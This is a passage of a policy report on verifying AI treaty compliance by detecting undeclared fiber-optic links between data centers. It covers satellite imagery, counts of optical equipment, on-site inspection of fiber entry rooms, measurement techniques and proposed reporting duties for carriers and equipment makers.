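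Ochs, Wiertz and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Risk Detection for Natural Gas Pipelines Using Low-Resolution Satellite Images*, tested ordinary satellite photographs with 3 m pixels. They collected 1,372 pairs of images, mostly taken about a week apart, in which construction or another risk to a pipeline appeared between the first image and the second. They trained several programs on most of the pairs and tested them on a tenth. One program found 81% of the changes, and 62% of its alerts were correct. When they penalized missed changes more heavily in training, it found 88%, but only 48% of its alerts were correct. One false alarm was a harvested field.

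A verifier should expect more false alarms than that, because every image pair in the study contained a real change and most pairs showing a quiet corridor would not. The verifier would probably also have a lower hit rate at any one place. Ochs and colleagues looked mainly for construction sites and farm activity, and they acknowledge that small objects may not be visible at 3 m resolution.

A long cable gives the verifier many chances to detect it. A verifier could miss most of a 1,000 km route and still notice the line, whereas a pipeline operator has to find a single excavator before it hits the pipe. But the chances aren't independent, because a plow that leaves no trace in 3 m images on one stretch will probably leave none on the next stretch of similar ground.

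Some pipeline operators now rely on satellites to monitor their pipelines. Orbital Eye's *LSNed replaces weekly routine helicopter patrols with continuous satellite monitoring* (2026) describes this change on a corridor between Rotterdam and Antwerp. Orbital Eye also reports 3,454 detections for the French gas operator NaTran in 2024, with an accuracy above 90%. That figure seems to be the share of alerts that were correct, so it doesn't measure how much digging the system missed. SGN, a British gas network, found in a trial that satellites increased coverage, but poor image quality made it harder for engineers to judge alerts.

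People on the ground may notice more than satellites or helicopters. The European Space Agency (ESA) cites industry figures in which the public detected 37% of pipeline safety incidents and inspection surveys detected 17%.

### Telling one trench from another

Even a perfect detector would find a lot of unrelated digging. At the rate in the Dutch trial, a 1,000 km corridor would have about 1,700 places with activity in eight months. The Netherlands is densely populated, but even a tenth of that rate would leave the verifier with about 170 places to explain.

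The verifier could rule out some other utility projects by how they look in the images. Large water and gas mains need wider trenches than fiber, and crews lay out lengths of pipe beside them. Overhead power lines need holes for their supports but no continuous trench. Fiber for homes branches into side streets, while a long-distance line usually continues straight. Small water pipes and buried power cables are harder to distinguish from fiber, at least until the verifier can see how far they go.

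A long-distance line for consumer broadband can look exactly like one for AI, and may be the same line. The bureau's assessment lists better rural broadband as the goal of Zayo's project. By the time the route opened, Converge Digest was describing it as designed for AI and cloud computing, with support for "distributed AI clusters". It also reported that a federal broadband grant had partly funded the route. Both descriptions can be true because the cable has room for many customers.

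Images also wouldn't show how much fiber crews installed. Zayo planned three conduits for most of the route and up to six on some stretches, and the bureau noted that the extra conduits wouldn't change the footprint or the installation method. At La Pine, Oregon, three other companies had applied to lay fiber along the same highway. A verifier who saw a crew there would need the permit to know whose cable it was.

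Existing software for finding construction may not be designed to detect cable laying. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto et al., 2023) describes a large American intelligence research program that searches satellite images for construction. The program's first phase covered only sites larger than 8,000 square meters and ignored roadworks without buildings. Software trained that way could find a new data center but would probably ignore the work of laying cable to it.

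A verifier could get more from images by comparing them with permit files. If fresh digging follows a road for 50 km and no office has a permit for it, that is a strong lead, whatever the trench contains. But images won't show any digging if a developer leases strands in a cable that is already in the ground.

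## Capacity added without digging, and counts of optical equipment

Many long-distance cables contain unused strands, so a developer can often add a lot of capacity between two AI sites without digging. This kind of link is the hardest to find from outside, because the cable and huts are already in place and the new equipment goes inside buildings.

Every link still needs transceivers, and most long ones need amplifiers. A verifier might therefore ask manufacturers how many units they made and trace where the units went. This could expose a very large network, but a small link needs so few units that ordinary counting errors would hide it.

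### Four ways to add capacity

The simplest way to add capacity without digging is to light unused strands. Most cables entering amplifier huts have 864 strands, according to *ILAs*, a question-and-answer page from Network Connex, a contractor that equips huts. Zayo plans at least twice that many strands on its popular new routes. The 65 Tbps link in the earlier two-site example would use four of the 864 strands, less than 0.5%. Even a link in Epoch AI's 23-site network would use only 28% of them.

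There seem to be no public figures on how many strands are lit on a typical route, but the size of the amplifier huts suggests that often only a minority may be. A 17-rack hut with older amplifiers can serve only 16% of the pairs in an 864-strand cable. Network Connex doubts that long routes will get 6,912-strand cables, because huts don't have the space and power to amplify so many strands. Newer amplifiers ease that limit. Ciena advertises 128 pairs per rack, which would let four racks serve all 432 pairs in an 864-strand cable. Carriers could therefore keep lighting unused strands in existing cables for years without building another hut.

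To light a fiber pair on the 1,100 km route, technicians would connect it to amplifiers in 13 huts and install transceivers at both ends. They visit the huts regularly, so a passer-by would see nothing unusual. The best evidence is the lease or the carrier's record of strand assignments.

If a route runs out of strands, its owner can pull another cable through spare conduit. On a route with three conduits, like most of Zayo's line to Reno, one might be full and the other two empty. If each empty conduit can hold an 864-strand cable, the route has room for another 1,728 strands.

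Crews feed the new cable in from access vaults and splice it every few kilometers. Ten crews, each covering 5 km a day, could finish 1,100 km in about three weeks. A satellite might photograph trucks beside open vaults, but repair crews look much the same. The purchase of 1,100 km of cable and the splicing contractor's work orders would be better evidence, and a city might have a permit for a lane closure.

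On a fiber pair that is already lit, the operator can add channels by installing more transceivers at the ends. Nothing changes along the route if the existing amplifiers can handle the new wavelengths. Many amplifiers cover only one range of wavelengths, called the C band. Adding the neighboring L band roughly doubles the space for channels but requires more amplifiers in every hut. If no new amplifiers are needed, the main traces of the upgrade are purchase records and the settings of the equipment at the ends.

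The operator can also fit faster transceivers. The telecom company Colt doubled its core capacity in a trial of 800 Gbps pluggable transceivers, according to Acacia, the Cisco subsidiary that makes them. The gain can be much smaller on a fiber pair that is already full, because a signal that changes faster takes up a wider band of wavelengths. Cisco (2026) lists 400, 800 and 1,600 Gbps transceivers that change the light signal about 60, 118 and 240 billion times a second, with the same number of bits in each change. One 1,600 Gbps channel therefore needs about as much of the fiber's spectrum as two 800 Gbps channels.

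Faster plugs therefore reduce the equipment needed more than the fiber needed. With 1,600 Gbps plugs, the 65 Tbps link would need 41 channels instead of 82, so a verifier would have half as many transceivers to look for.

Upgrades to the equipment at the ends of a fiber pair matter most for the declaration threshold on pairs shared with other customers, where only the developer's own channels count. A developer with one 800 Gbps channel on a shared pair is below the 1 Tbps threshold, and adding a second takes it above.

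### Hollow-core and multi-core fiber

Hollow-core and multi-core fiber could also add capacity without a trench, but only if crews pull new cable through existing conduit. Hollow-core fiber cuts light delay by about a third, which hardly matters for training. In the 65 Tbps example, the delay would fall from 5.5 to 3.7 milliseconds, and the capacity needed would fall by less than 1%. Hollow-core fiber's longer reach between huts matters more to a verifier. Network Connex has seen this fiber only on campuses, although there are reports of wider use.

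A multi-core fiber has several separate paths for light inside one strand of glass. *Scaling AI infrastructure with multi-core and hollow-core fiber* (Puri, 2026) presents both types of fiber as ways to get more from AI networks, but Puri heads STL, a cable maker, and has an interest in selling them. Multi-core fiber is due to enter commercial use under the Atlantic. Sofia Connect reports that Meta's Petal cable, planned for 2029, will use it to carry 1 Pbps between the United States and France. That is almost four-fifths of the combined capacity of all 12 Atlantic cables in 2022.

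Counting strands would understate the capacity of a multi-core cable. An agreement that sets its threshold in fiber pairs should count each pair of cores as a separate pair.

### What a link needs

Links longer than about 10 km normally use coherent transceivers, which encode data in the phase of the light as well as its brightness. The table shows the main equipment for an 1,100 km link with 13 huts, if each channel carries 800 Gbps.

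| Equipment | 65 Tbps link on two new pairs | 3.2 Tbps link on one new pair | 3.2 Tbps link on a pair the carrier already lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent transceivers | 164 | 8 | 8 |
| Multiplexers | 4 | 2 | None |
| Amplifiers at the ends | 8 | 4 | None |
| Amplifiers in huts | 52 | 26 | None |

Each channel needs a transceiver at each end, so 82 channels need 164. Each strand needs an amplifier in every hut, and usually one more at each end.

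Distance can change these numbers. *Introducing the Pluggable Applications Forecast* (2026), by the market research firm Cignal AI, puts the reach of the most popular 800 Gbps pluggable transceivers at up to 1,000 km with amplifiers along the way. An 1,100 km link might have to run them at 400 Gbps, which would double the number of transceivers to 328 for the larger link and 16 for the smaller one. Over distances of up to 150 km, the same transceivers need no huts.

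Amplifiers would be easier to count than transceivers because they stay in one place for years, but a link doesn't always need new ones. Nokia's module amplifies four pairs, so if every hut on a route has a module with two pairs to spare, the carrier could light both pairs of the 65 Tbps link without buying another amplifier for the huts.

### The companies that make the equipment

A handful of companies make most of the world's long-distance optical equipment. Huawei, Ciena, Nokia, ZTE and Cisco had the highest revenue in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro Group reported in Fierce Network's *Dell’Oro*. Ciena and Nokia alone supply more than 85% of open line systems, the amplifiers and multiplexers that cloud companies buy separately from the transceivers.

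Coherent transceivers have a similar bottleneck in the signal-processing chip each one contains. At 400 Gbps, Acacia and Marvell dominated the market for these chips. Cignal AI's *Tracking the Coherent DSP Supply Chain 2026* (2026) forecasts more competition at 800 Gbps, with Cisco, Ciena and Nokia sharing Meta's early orders. Suppliers are also merging. In November, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts. Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* gives the first half of 2028 as the expected closing date.

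This concentration would help a verifier, who could get most of the world's production figures from fewer than ten companies. But two of the five largest are Chinese and one is Finnish, so neither the United States nor China could collect the figures alone.

Market researchers already collect some counts of optical equipment. Dell'Oro's quarterly report lists each manufacturer's revenue, average prices and units shipped at each speed, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2025). Cignal AI reports sales separately for cloud companies, telecom carriers, and businesses and governments. These categories are useful to investors, but a verifier would need the buyers' names and delivery addresses.

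The totals are also much too rough to reveal a small link. Dell'Oro put the 2025 market at about $16 billion, while Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026) put it at $16.5 billion. The firms probably define the market differently, but at about $5,000 each, the $500 million difference would buy 100,000 transceivers, 600 times as many as the 65 Tbps link needs.

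### A shortage in 2026

Dell'Oro found that worldwide sales of optical transport equipment rose 24% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* reports that sales to North American cloud companies rose 75%. Jimmy Yu, a vice president at Dell'Oro, believes that growth in sales to cloud companies would have exceeded 100% if manufacturers could have met demand. Some manufacturers are quoting delivery dates in 2028. Blackman (2026), in *Best RAN growth in five years, but 5G outlook remains flat*, also gives the 24% figure and attributes the growth to AI.

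The shortage makes it harder for a newcomer to equip a link at short notice. It also means suppliers' order books show who wants equipment, sometimes two years before delivery. But the largest cloud companies can reserve supplies years ahead, and they are among the developers most likely to own two large AI sites. A company already buying tens of thousands of transceivers for declared links could get another 164 without placing a suspicious order.

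The shortage also encourages adding capacity to existing fiber, which is the kind of growth that is hardest to see. According to the same blog post, network engineers will probably spend the next 18 to 24 months doing this, partly by adding the L band.

### A material balance

Nuclear inspectors check for missing uranium or plutonium with a material balance, which compares the amount that should exist with the amount they can find. For transceivers, the balance would be:

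units made = units installed at declared places + stock + scrap + unexplained

Cignal AI expects manufacturers to ship more than 200,000 of the new 800 Gbps coherent plugs in 2026. The table shows a balance for exactly 200,000 plugs, and all its numbers except that total are illustrative.

| Item | Units | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 200,000 | ±200 (0.1%) |
| Installed at declared places | 170,000 | ±1,700 (1%) |
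| Stock | 25,000 | ±750 (3%) |
| Scrap | 3,000 | ±600 (20%) |
| Unexplained | 2,000 | About ±2,000 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others, or about 2,000. So the 2,000 unexplained units could all be counting mistakes. The 65 Tbps link needs 164 transceivers, about a twelfth of the error, and the 3.2 Tbps link needs eight. The verifier would need a combined error well below 0.08% of production to notice 164 missing units, and below 0.004% to notice eight.

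The number of units made is the easiest to establish, because manufacturers test and invoice every one. The number in use is harder, because it depends on the records of hundreds of operators, who move plugs between switches, keep spares and send faulty ones back for repair. The number scrapped is the least certain, because a company that replaces 400 Gbps plugs with 800 Gbps ones may sell, store or discard the old ones. Acacia reported in *Expands Coherent Pluggable Portfolio with New Bright QSFP28 100ZR Module* (March 2026) that it had shipped ports for 750,000 channels of 400 Gbps, so a lot of old equipment will soon be available for reuse.

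Stock can change quickly with the market. During the pandemic, Ciena's customers filled their warehouses and then asked to delay deliveries. Ciena executives said in June 2026 that they were seeing nothing like that, according to 鲍's *Ciena电话会：业绩狂飙40%*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. If they are right, this is a good time to start a balance, because there is relatively little stock to count. But a manufacturer can see only part of its customers' stock.

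A balance for one year would not be enough, because a link could use older transceivers. Cisco once counted 650,000 coherent ports shipped by itself and Acacia, and Cignal AI estimated that these were about a quarter of all those deployed. That implies a total of 2.6 million, which has grown since. A 1% error in that total would be 26,000, more than the 15,000 transceivers on one link of Epoch AI's 23-site network. The problem will get worse as production grows. Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* describes 800 Gbps coherent plugs as "ramping toward millions of units".

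Counting is even less useful for sites within about 10 km of each other, which can use the same kinds of plugs that connect equipment inside data centers. Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million of the faster ones in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). Many of them can't reach another campus, but a verifier looking for eight that connect two campuses would have to find about one in every 2.5 million.

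### Serial numbers, registration and supplier reports

A verifier could do much better with a separate balance for each developer, but that would require confidential reports from suppliers because public announcements leave out too much. In November 2026, for example, the American manufacturer Applied Optoelectronics announced that a large cloud company would buy at least $1.5 billion of 800 Gbps transceivers in 2027. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* notes that the announcement didn't name the customer or say how far the transceivers reach.

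The manufacturer usually knows the customer. Cignal AI estimates that more than 80% of revenue from coherent plugs comes from direct sales to network operators. The other plugs are sold with routers or other equipment, often by a different company, so the verifier would have to avoid counting a plug twice, once when its maker sells it and again when the equipment company does.

If suppliers reported selling 40,000 coherent plugs to one developer, a 1% error in the developer's own count would be 400 plugs, more than twice the number in the 65 Tbps link. Serial numbers could reduce that error. Each plug stores its serial number electronically, and its switch can read the number through a standard interface, so a developer could automatically list every plug in its declared sites. The verifier would compare that list with the suppliers' and ask the developer to produce any plugs missing from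 its list.

A dishonest developer could add the missing plugs to the list for a declared site, since it controls the switches that supply the readings. Inspectors could guard against this by checking a random sample by hand. If 164 of the 40,000 entries were false, checking about 720 plugs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only eight were false, inspectors would have to check about 12,500 plugs, nearly a third of the total, for the same chance. A single wrong entry would be weak evidence of cheating, because staff sometimes move a plug without updating the records.

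A registration rule would go further and require every owner to report where each coherent transceiver is and when it moves. It would cover carriers and resellers as well as AI developers, so a developer couldn't avoid the check by having another company buy the transceivers. But the register would list perhaps millions of devices small enough to hold in one hand, most of them in ordinary telecom networks, and honest mistakes would account for far more missing transceivers than undeclared links would. Carriers could more easily register amplifiers, which are fewer and rarely move, but that list would not show whose channels pass through them.

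The table shows how useful these measures are for links of different sizes. Shares are calculated from a total of 200,000 transceivers, roughly the forecast for 2026.

| Link or network | 800 Gbps transceivers | Share of a year's output | Measure that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 23-site network | 345,000 | 173% | Suppliers' total sales |
| One link in that network | 15,000 | 7.5% | Suppliers' reports on each customer |
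| Two sites, 65 Tbps | 164 | 0.08% | Serial numbers, with spot checks by hand |
| Two sites, 3.2 Tbps | 8 | 0.004% | Probably none |
| Two sites, at the 1 Tbps threshold | 4 | 0.002% | Probably none |

Serial numbers are worth requiring for the 65 Tbps case, because suppliers already record them and checking several hundred transceivers is manageable. At first they would work only for new equipment, since nobody has a complete list of the transceivers already in use. For links of a few terabits per second, a verifier has a better chance of finding the fiber strands than the transceivers, because a developer can hide eight transceivers among 40,000, but each of its sites has only a limited number of cables leaving it.

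## Inspecting fiber entry points and meet-me rooms

A verifier looking for an undeclared link between two declared sites already knows where both ends are. The cable may cross 1,100 km of open country, but it has to cross each site's boundary. If inspectors can account for every strand that crosses a site's boundary, they have checked every possible fiber link from that site, including links that needed no new permits, digging or huts. There is also much less to search, because 50 AI sites have 50 boundaries but 1,225 possible pairs.

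*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centers as labor-intensive but deployable now. Nobody appears to have published a trial of inspecting an AI site for fiber links, so the evidence for this method comes from ordinary telecom practice and arms control.

### From the fence to the transceiver

The parties first have to agree on the boundary of a site. If a whole campus counts as one site, the boundary is the property line. If each building counts as its own site, inspectors also have to account for the cables between buildings, which can outnumber those that leave the campus.

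Before the visit, the developer would hand over building plans, drawings of the conduits, a list of carriers and the records for each fiber panel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for finding restricted chips, in which the company submits documents, inspectors compare serial numbers with what they find, and a report lists any discrepancies. The paper also advises inspectors to check who is showing them around, because in one case a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

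Countries give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design information about their nuclear plants, and its inspectors check that the plants match, starting during construction. Construction is also the best time to count conduits at an AI site, before crews fill the trenches and pour the floors. In Iraq before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the declared parts of the Tuwaitha nuclear complex while secret work went on in other buildings there. To avoid missing such work, inspectors at an AI campus would need access to every building, including those without chips.

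Inspectors would walk the boundary and open the access vaults. They can use an electronic locator to find buried cables that contain metal, but may need ground-penetrating radar to find those that don't. They should also check the site's electrical substation, because power companies often run fiber inside the wire along the top of a transmission line.

At each entry point, the inspectors would count the cables and read the print on each sheath, or outer jacket. The print normally gives the number of strands and includes length marks at regular intervals. If the mark is 1,240 meters at the wall and 1,310 meters at the panel, there should be 70 meters of cable between them.

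The cables usually lead to an entry room or a meet-me room. From there, the inspectors would follow short fibers called cross-connects to the multiplexers and transceivers, then list each transceiver by type and speed. Every lit strand should lead to equipment on the list, and every long-distance transceiver should lead to a strand. An illustrative site with four 864-strand cables might produce this account:

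| Use | Strands |
|---|---|
| Lit, to declared AI sites | 480 |
| Lit, to internet providers and customers | 96 |
| Lit, to the developer's offices and other buildings | 24 |
| Unlit and sealed | 2,852 |
| Unexplained | 4 |
| Total | 3,456 |

The four unexplained strands stand out because all the strands are in one place and inspectors can count them again. The 65 Tbps link in the earlier two-site example also needs exactly four strands.

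A labeling mistake could still explain the four strands. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. The parties would need to settle in advance how the developer can explain a discrepancy and how long it has to do so.

### Light tests and seals

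An optical power meter measures the light coming out of a strand, but someone has to unplug the strand first. A clip-on detector avoids this by bending the strand slightly so that a little light leaks out. Either tool can show whether a strand is lit, but not which customer uses it or how many channels it carries. At one minute per strand, testing all 3,456 strands would take one team about 58 hours, or four teams about two working days.

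A strand that is dark during the visit could be lit an hour later, so inspectors would seal the unused strands. A seal doesn't stop anyone from using a strand, but it shows afterward that someone has opened the cover. Inspectors on a later visit would therefore have a chance of detecting a link that had already been disconnected.

Sealing whole trays would be better than sealing single strands. If each of the 2,852 unlit strands had its own seal and someone had opened four of the seals, inspectors would have to check about 1,500 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one opened seal. If the developer moved the unlit strands into separate trays of 144, inspectors could check all 20 tray seals.

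A seal on a tray doesn't protect the cable between the tray and the wall. ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, which sets US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, requires "control of the cable infrastructure", and officials can have some telephone wiring outside the secure room enclosed in a sealed metal channel. An AI site could enclose its incoming fiber the same way and put seals on the joints.

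### Why a reflectometer may not find the far end

A reflectometer sends a light pulse down the fiber and times its echoes. The glass scatters a little light back from every point, and the amount changes suddenly at joints and breaks. An echo from 80 km away returns after 800 microseconds. According to *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026), the instrument can resolve details to within meters inside a single span between amplifiers.

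If a strand runs to another site without an amplifier, the reflectometer can often measure its full length. If the developer's next campus were 78 km away by cable, a reading of 78 km would be strong evidence that the strand runs there. Inspectors can also compare the pattern of joints with the carrier's splice diagrams to see which cable the strand follows.

On a longer link, the echoes normally stop at the first amplifier, because amplifiers contain isolators, which let light through in only one direction. *Distributed acoustic sensing for ocean applications* (2025) calls the amplifiers in undersea cables "effectively one-way gates" for this reason. A strand to another AI site and a strand to an ordinary office could therefore produce the same trace, showing about 80 km of glass and then no further echoes. Some undersea cables are an exception, because their amplifiers return a little light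 along the other strand of the pair.

More reflectometers would help only if the verifier could put them along the route. By the counting rule in *Cost and Power-Consumption Analysis for Power Profile Monitoring with Multiple Monitors* (2024), an 1,100 km route with 14 spans would need reflectometers in 12 huts as well as at both ends.

### Measuring the whole link from one end

The data signal does travel the whole way, and it spreads out as it goes because different wavelengths move through glass at slightly different speeds, an effect called dispersion. Long-distance transceivers measure the total spread to correct it, and many can report the figure.

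*Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC* (Sasai, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026) reports a spread of 16.8 picoseconds per kilometer for each nanometer of wavelength in the fiber it tested. Over 1,100 km, the spread would total about 18,500 picoseconds per nanometer. An inspector who read that number could divide it by 16.8 to get the cable's length in kilometers. If the cable is at most 20% longer than a straight line, the other end would be roughly 920 to 1,100 km away, which might rule out most of the developer's other sites. The result would be wrong if the route used a different kind of fiber or equipment that reverses the spreading.

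Sasai and colleagues also built a receiver that estimates the light's power at points along the link. The glass slightly distorts the signal, more so where the light is stronger. Dispersion gives the distortion a different pattern depending on where it occurs. On a 1,005 km test link with 13 spans, the receiver estimated the power every 2.1 km. The estimates showed the amplifiers, as well as three faults the researchers had added. The receiver used ordinary 400 Gbps traffic and worked with another manufacturer's transmitter. The researchers also tested it with 800 Gbps traffic over 450 km.

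For a verifier, the most useful result might be the list of span lengths. If they were 74, 83 and 79 km, for example, inspectors could look for a route with huts spaced at those intervals. The method also seems practical outside a laboratory. *Leveraging Digital Twin Technologies* (2026) reports that a similar measurement on installed fiber at Duke University took less than an hour, including setup and adjustments. But if equipment regenerates the signal along the way, both the map and the dispersion reading cover only the route after that point.

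### Confirming the connection

Inspectors could test a suspected link directly by interrupting the light on a strand at one site in an agreed pattern and looking for a strand with the same pattern at the other. Ten on-or-off steps allow 1,024 patterns, enough in principle to distinguish every strand in an 864-strand cable. However, the test would interrupt traffic, and regeneration could hide the pattern.

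If an independent carrier owns the fiber, the carrier's strand assignments may settle the question without interrupting anything. They are also the best evidence when the signal passes through a third building. For fiber the developer owns, the verifier would need the two-ended test or visits to huts along the route.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
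| Power meter or clip-on detector | Whether a strand is lit | One site | Gives no information about the route |
| Reflectometer | Length and joints up to the first amplifier | One site | Usually can't reach the far end of a long link |
| Dispersion reading | Approximate length of the whole link | A working transceiver at one site | Depends on the type of fiber |
| Map of power along the fiber | Distances between amplifiers | A suitable receiver at one site | New, and stops where equipment regenerates the signal |
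| Switching test | Whether a strand joins two sites | Both sites at once | Interrupts traffic; regeneration can hide the pattern |
| Carrier's strand assignments | The named endpoints | The carrier's records | May not exist for developer-owned fiber |

### Between visits

The developer could add a line the day after the inspectors leave. With four randomly timed visits a year, the chance that at least one falls within a 100-day training run is about two in three. With twelve, it is about 96%. Even then, the developer might have time to disconnect the equipment before inspectors reached it. Seals would help with strands already in the building, but not with a new cable brought in through a different wall.

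Arms control offers a model for permanent monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the exit of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock. Vehicles large enough to carry a missile had to use a single portal, which could have at most one road and one railroad line. The treaty allowed up to two other exits, with sensors to monitor them. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Utah.

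An AI agreement could similarly require all outside fiber to enter through one or two agreed rooms. Two rooms would let the developer keep a backup route. Any working fiber entering elsewhere would break the rule, whatever its purpose, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove where it went.

Fiber is harder to confine than missiles, since a cable with hundreds of strands fits through a hole about as wide as a thumb. But a missile leaves a factory only once, whereas inspectors have many chances to find a cable because it has to stay in place for as long as the link operates.

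Inspectors could monitor the entry rooms with cameras and use light sensors to detect when someone used a sealed strand. They could also use the cable around a site to detect digging. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks* (2026) describes instruments that detect vibrations through changes in the light scattered back along a fiber. One instrument can cover tens of kilometers or more at roughly one-meter resolution, and in one test over 80 km, the sensing didn't affect data traffic on the same fiber. Inspectors could use an alarm to decide where to look, though an ordinary repair could also set one off.

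### Gateways that assume there is no other way out

A different kind of permanent monitor examines the traffic at a site's outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, proposes a gateway that would compute a digital fingerprint of everything passing through it. A verifier could later use the fingerprints to check the developer's account of what its chips had been doing.

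Cankaya and colleagues assume that the gateway is the facility's only outside connection, and say this requires "robust physical monitoring that we do not address". If another fiber left the building, the gateway's records could be accurate and still omit that fiber's traffic.

Cankaya makes the same assumption in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The study lists "no bypass" among the requirements for taps, which copy the traffic on a line. It says taps at the edge of a data center would capture everything that enters or leaves, provided the facility has no other connection. The equipment would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center, but that figure excludes the physical security needed to keep traffic from going around the taps.

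Cankaya's later system overview gives more detail on that security, calling for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling and everyone who enters, with random checks of seals and optical parts. But it describes defenses against bypassing the taps as "less established" than standards for secure rooms, at least when they have to be retrofitted to many existing sites. A count of incoming strands would supply part of the information both designs rely on, and the gateways could then monitor the connections that inspectors had found.

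### Secrets and site security

Developers would worry about a full trace, which could take inspectors past the chips and reveal how the network is arranged. The entry rooms are usually separate from the computing halls, so inspectors could do much of their work without entering the halls. Where the trace continued into a hall, staff could cover unrelated equipment and handle the fibers while inspectors watched. In a building with many tenants, they could also cover the other customers' names.

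The tests don't have to expose traffic. A power meter doesn't read data, and Sasai and colleagues' receiver produces its map inside the transceiver. They say one reason not to send the raw signal to an outside computer is that doing so could expose sensitive information.

Inspectors would still learn where a few cuts could disconnect the site, and they could use their instruments as cover for spying. The developer could supply the instruments instead, and inspectors could first test them on strands of known length. Alternatively, the inspectors could bring two identical instruments and let the developer choose one to take apart.

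Strict security could make a site easier to inspect. To protect an AI developer's most sensitive systems, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a network with no external connections, two encryption devices on each link between facilities, and physical limits on how much data can leave the areas that hold a model's weights. A developer that followed the standard would already have to know and control every cable leaving that network. But it might strongly resist letting a foreign government add monitors to the network.

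Sites with thousands of strands would take longer to check, but most of those strands aren't needed to serve users. Cankaya's tap study estimates that a site with 200,000 AI chips needs at least 600 Gbps for this, less than a single 800 Gbps channel can carry. Management traffic and file transfers would add to that, and declared training links could add far more. The developer could explain what each group of lit strands is for and let inspectors seal the rest.

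If a developer refused to open a room, inspectors couldn't complete the count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a verifier could presume a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. It also recommends interviewing staff. The technicians who connect strands would be good to interview because they might remember work missing from the records.

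An inspection is weakest when an undeclared link shares a fiber pair with declared traffic, as the four channels of the 3.2 Tbps link could. The number of lit strands would then match the declaration. Inspectors might notice four long-distance transceivers that the declared traffic didn't need, but they would probably have to ask the carrier where those channels went.

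## What telecom operators would have to declare

Inspectors can call a fiber strand undeclared only if somebody had a duty to declare it. No published draft of an AI agreement appears to give telecom carriers that duty, and the drafts contain very little about links between sites. A verifier would need new rules on who reports, what they report and how soon.

### Links in existing proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Each country would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Each country would also give a central technical body a register of those chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The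 register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, along with their "associated interconnects". The draft doesn't define that phrase, which could mean cables inside a building, links to another city or both.

Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have more than 25 Gbps of total bandwidth between machines. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbps because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so the test is useful for finding small groups of chips in homes and offices. Large data centers usually have connections faster than 25 Gbps, so the test, read literally, would merge most of them into one cluster. It wouldn't show which pairs of data centers have enough fiber for ordinary joint training.

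Other proposals concentrate on chips too. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare any large amounts of AI computing power they own and how they use it. Chips that one company controls would count as a single cluster even if they are spread over many locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips more than data centers, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. It also suggests limiting the bandwidth into and out of groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a larger training run.

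In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training across sites will work with little loss of efficiency, so they conclude that rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers two violations, unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. An undeclared link between two authorized data centers could be evidence of unauthorized training but would not itself be a violation.

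*How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the four main ones here, into 34 categories. None of the categories is for carrier reports or link declarations. The closest is limits on bandwidth or delay, which five of the proposals include. A small provision can be hidden in a broad category, as with the interconnects in the draft register, but a reporting duty for a whole industry would probably have stood out.

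This omission makes sense for an agreement that limits total training and checks what every chip is doing. If those checks worked, they would reveal a joint training run whichever fiber carried it. Under a per-site cap, however, links matter because they determine what counts as a site. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could circumvent the chip checks until research makes substantial progress. A link declaration could start sooner because it would mostly use records that companies already keep.

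### Who would report, and when

The duty to declare should cover the suppliers of the company running a site as well as the company itself, because the site operator is the one most likely to be hiding something.

| Who reports | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Every strand that crosses the site's boundary; for each link to another AI site, the far end, route, strand count, lit capacity and suppliers | Before a new link carries data, plus a full list every quarter |
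| Carrier or other owner of dark fiber | Strands and channels that end at an AI site or serve an AI developer; both ends of its segment, the customer and the next carrier | When service starts, changes or ends, plus a full list every quarter |
| Reseller | The company that it supplies | When service starts or changes |
| Equipment maker | Serial numbers and delivery addresses of long-distance transceivers and amplifiers sold to AI developers and carriers | Every quarter |

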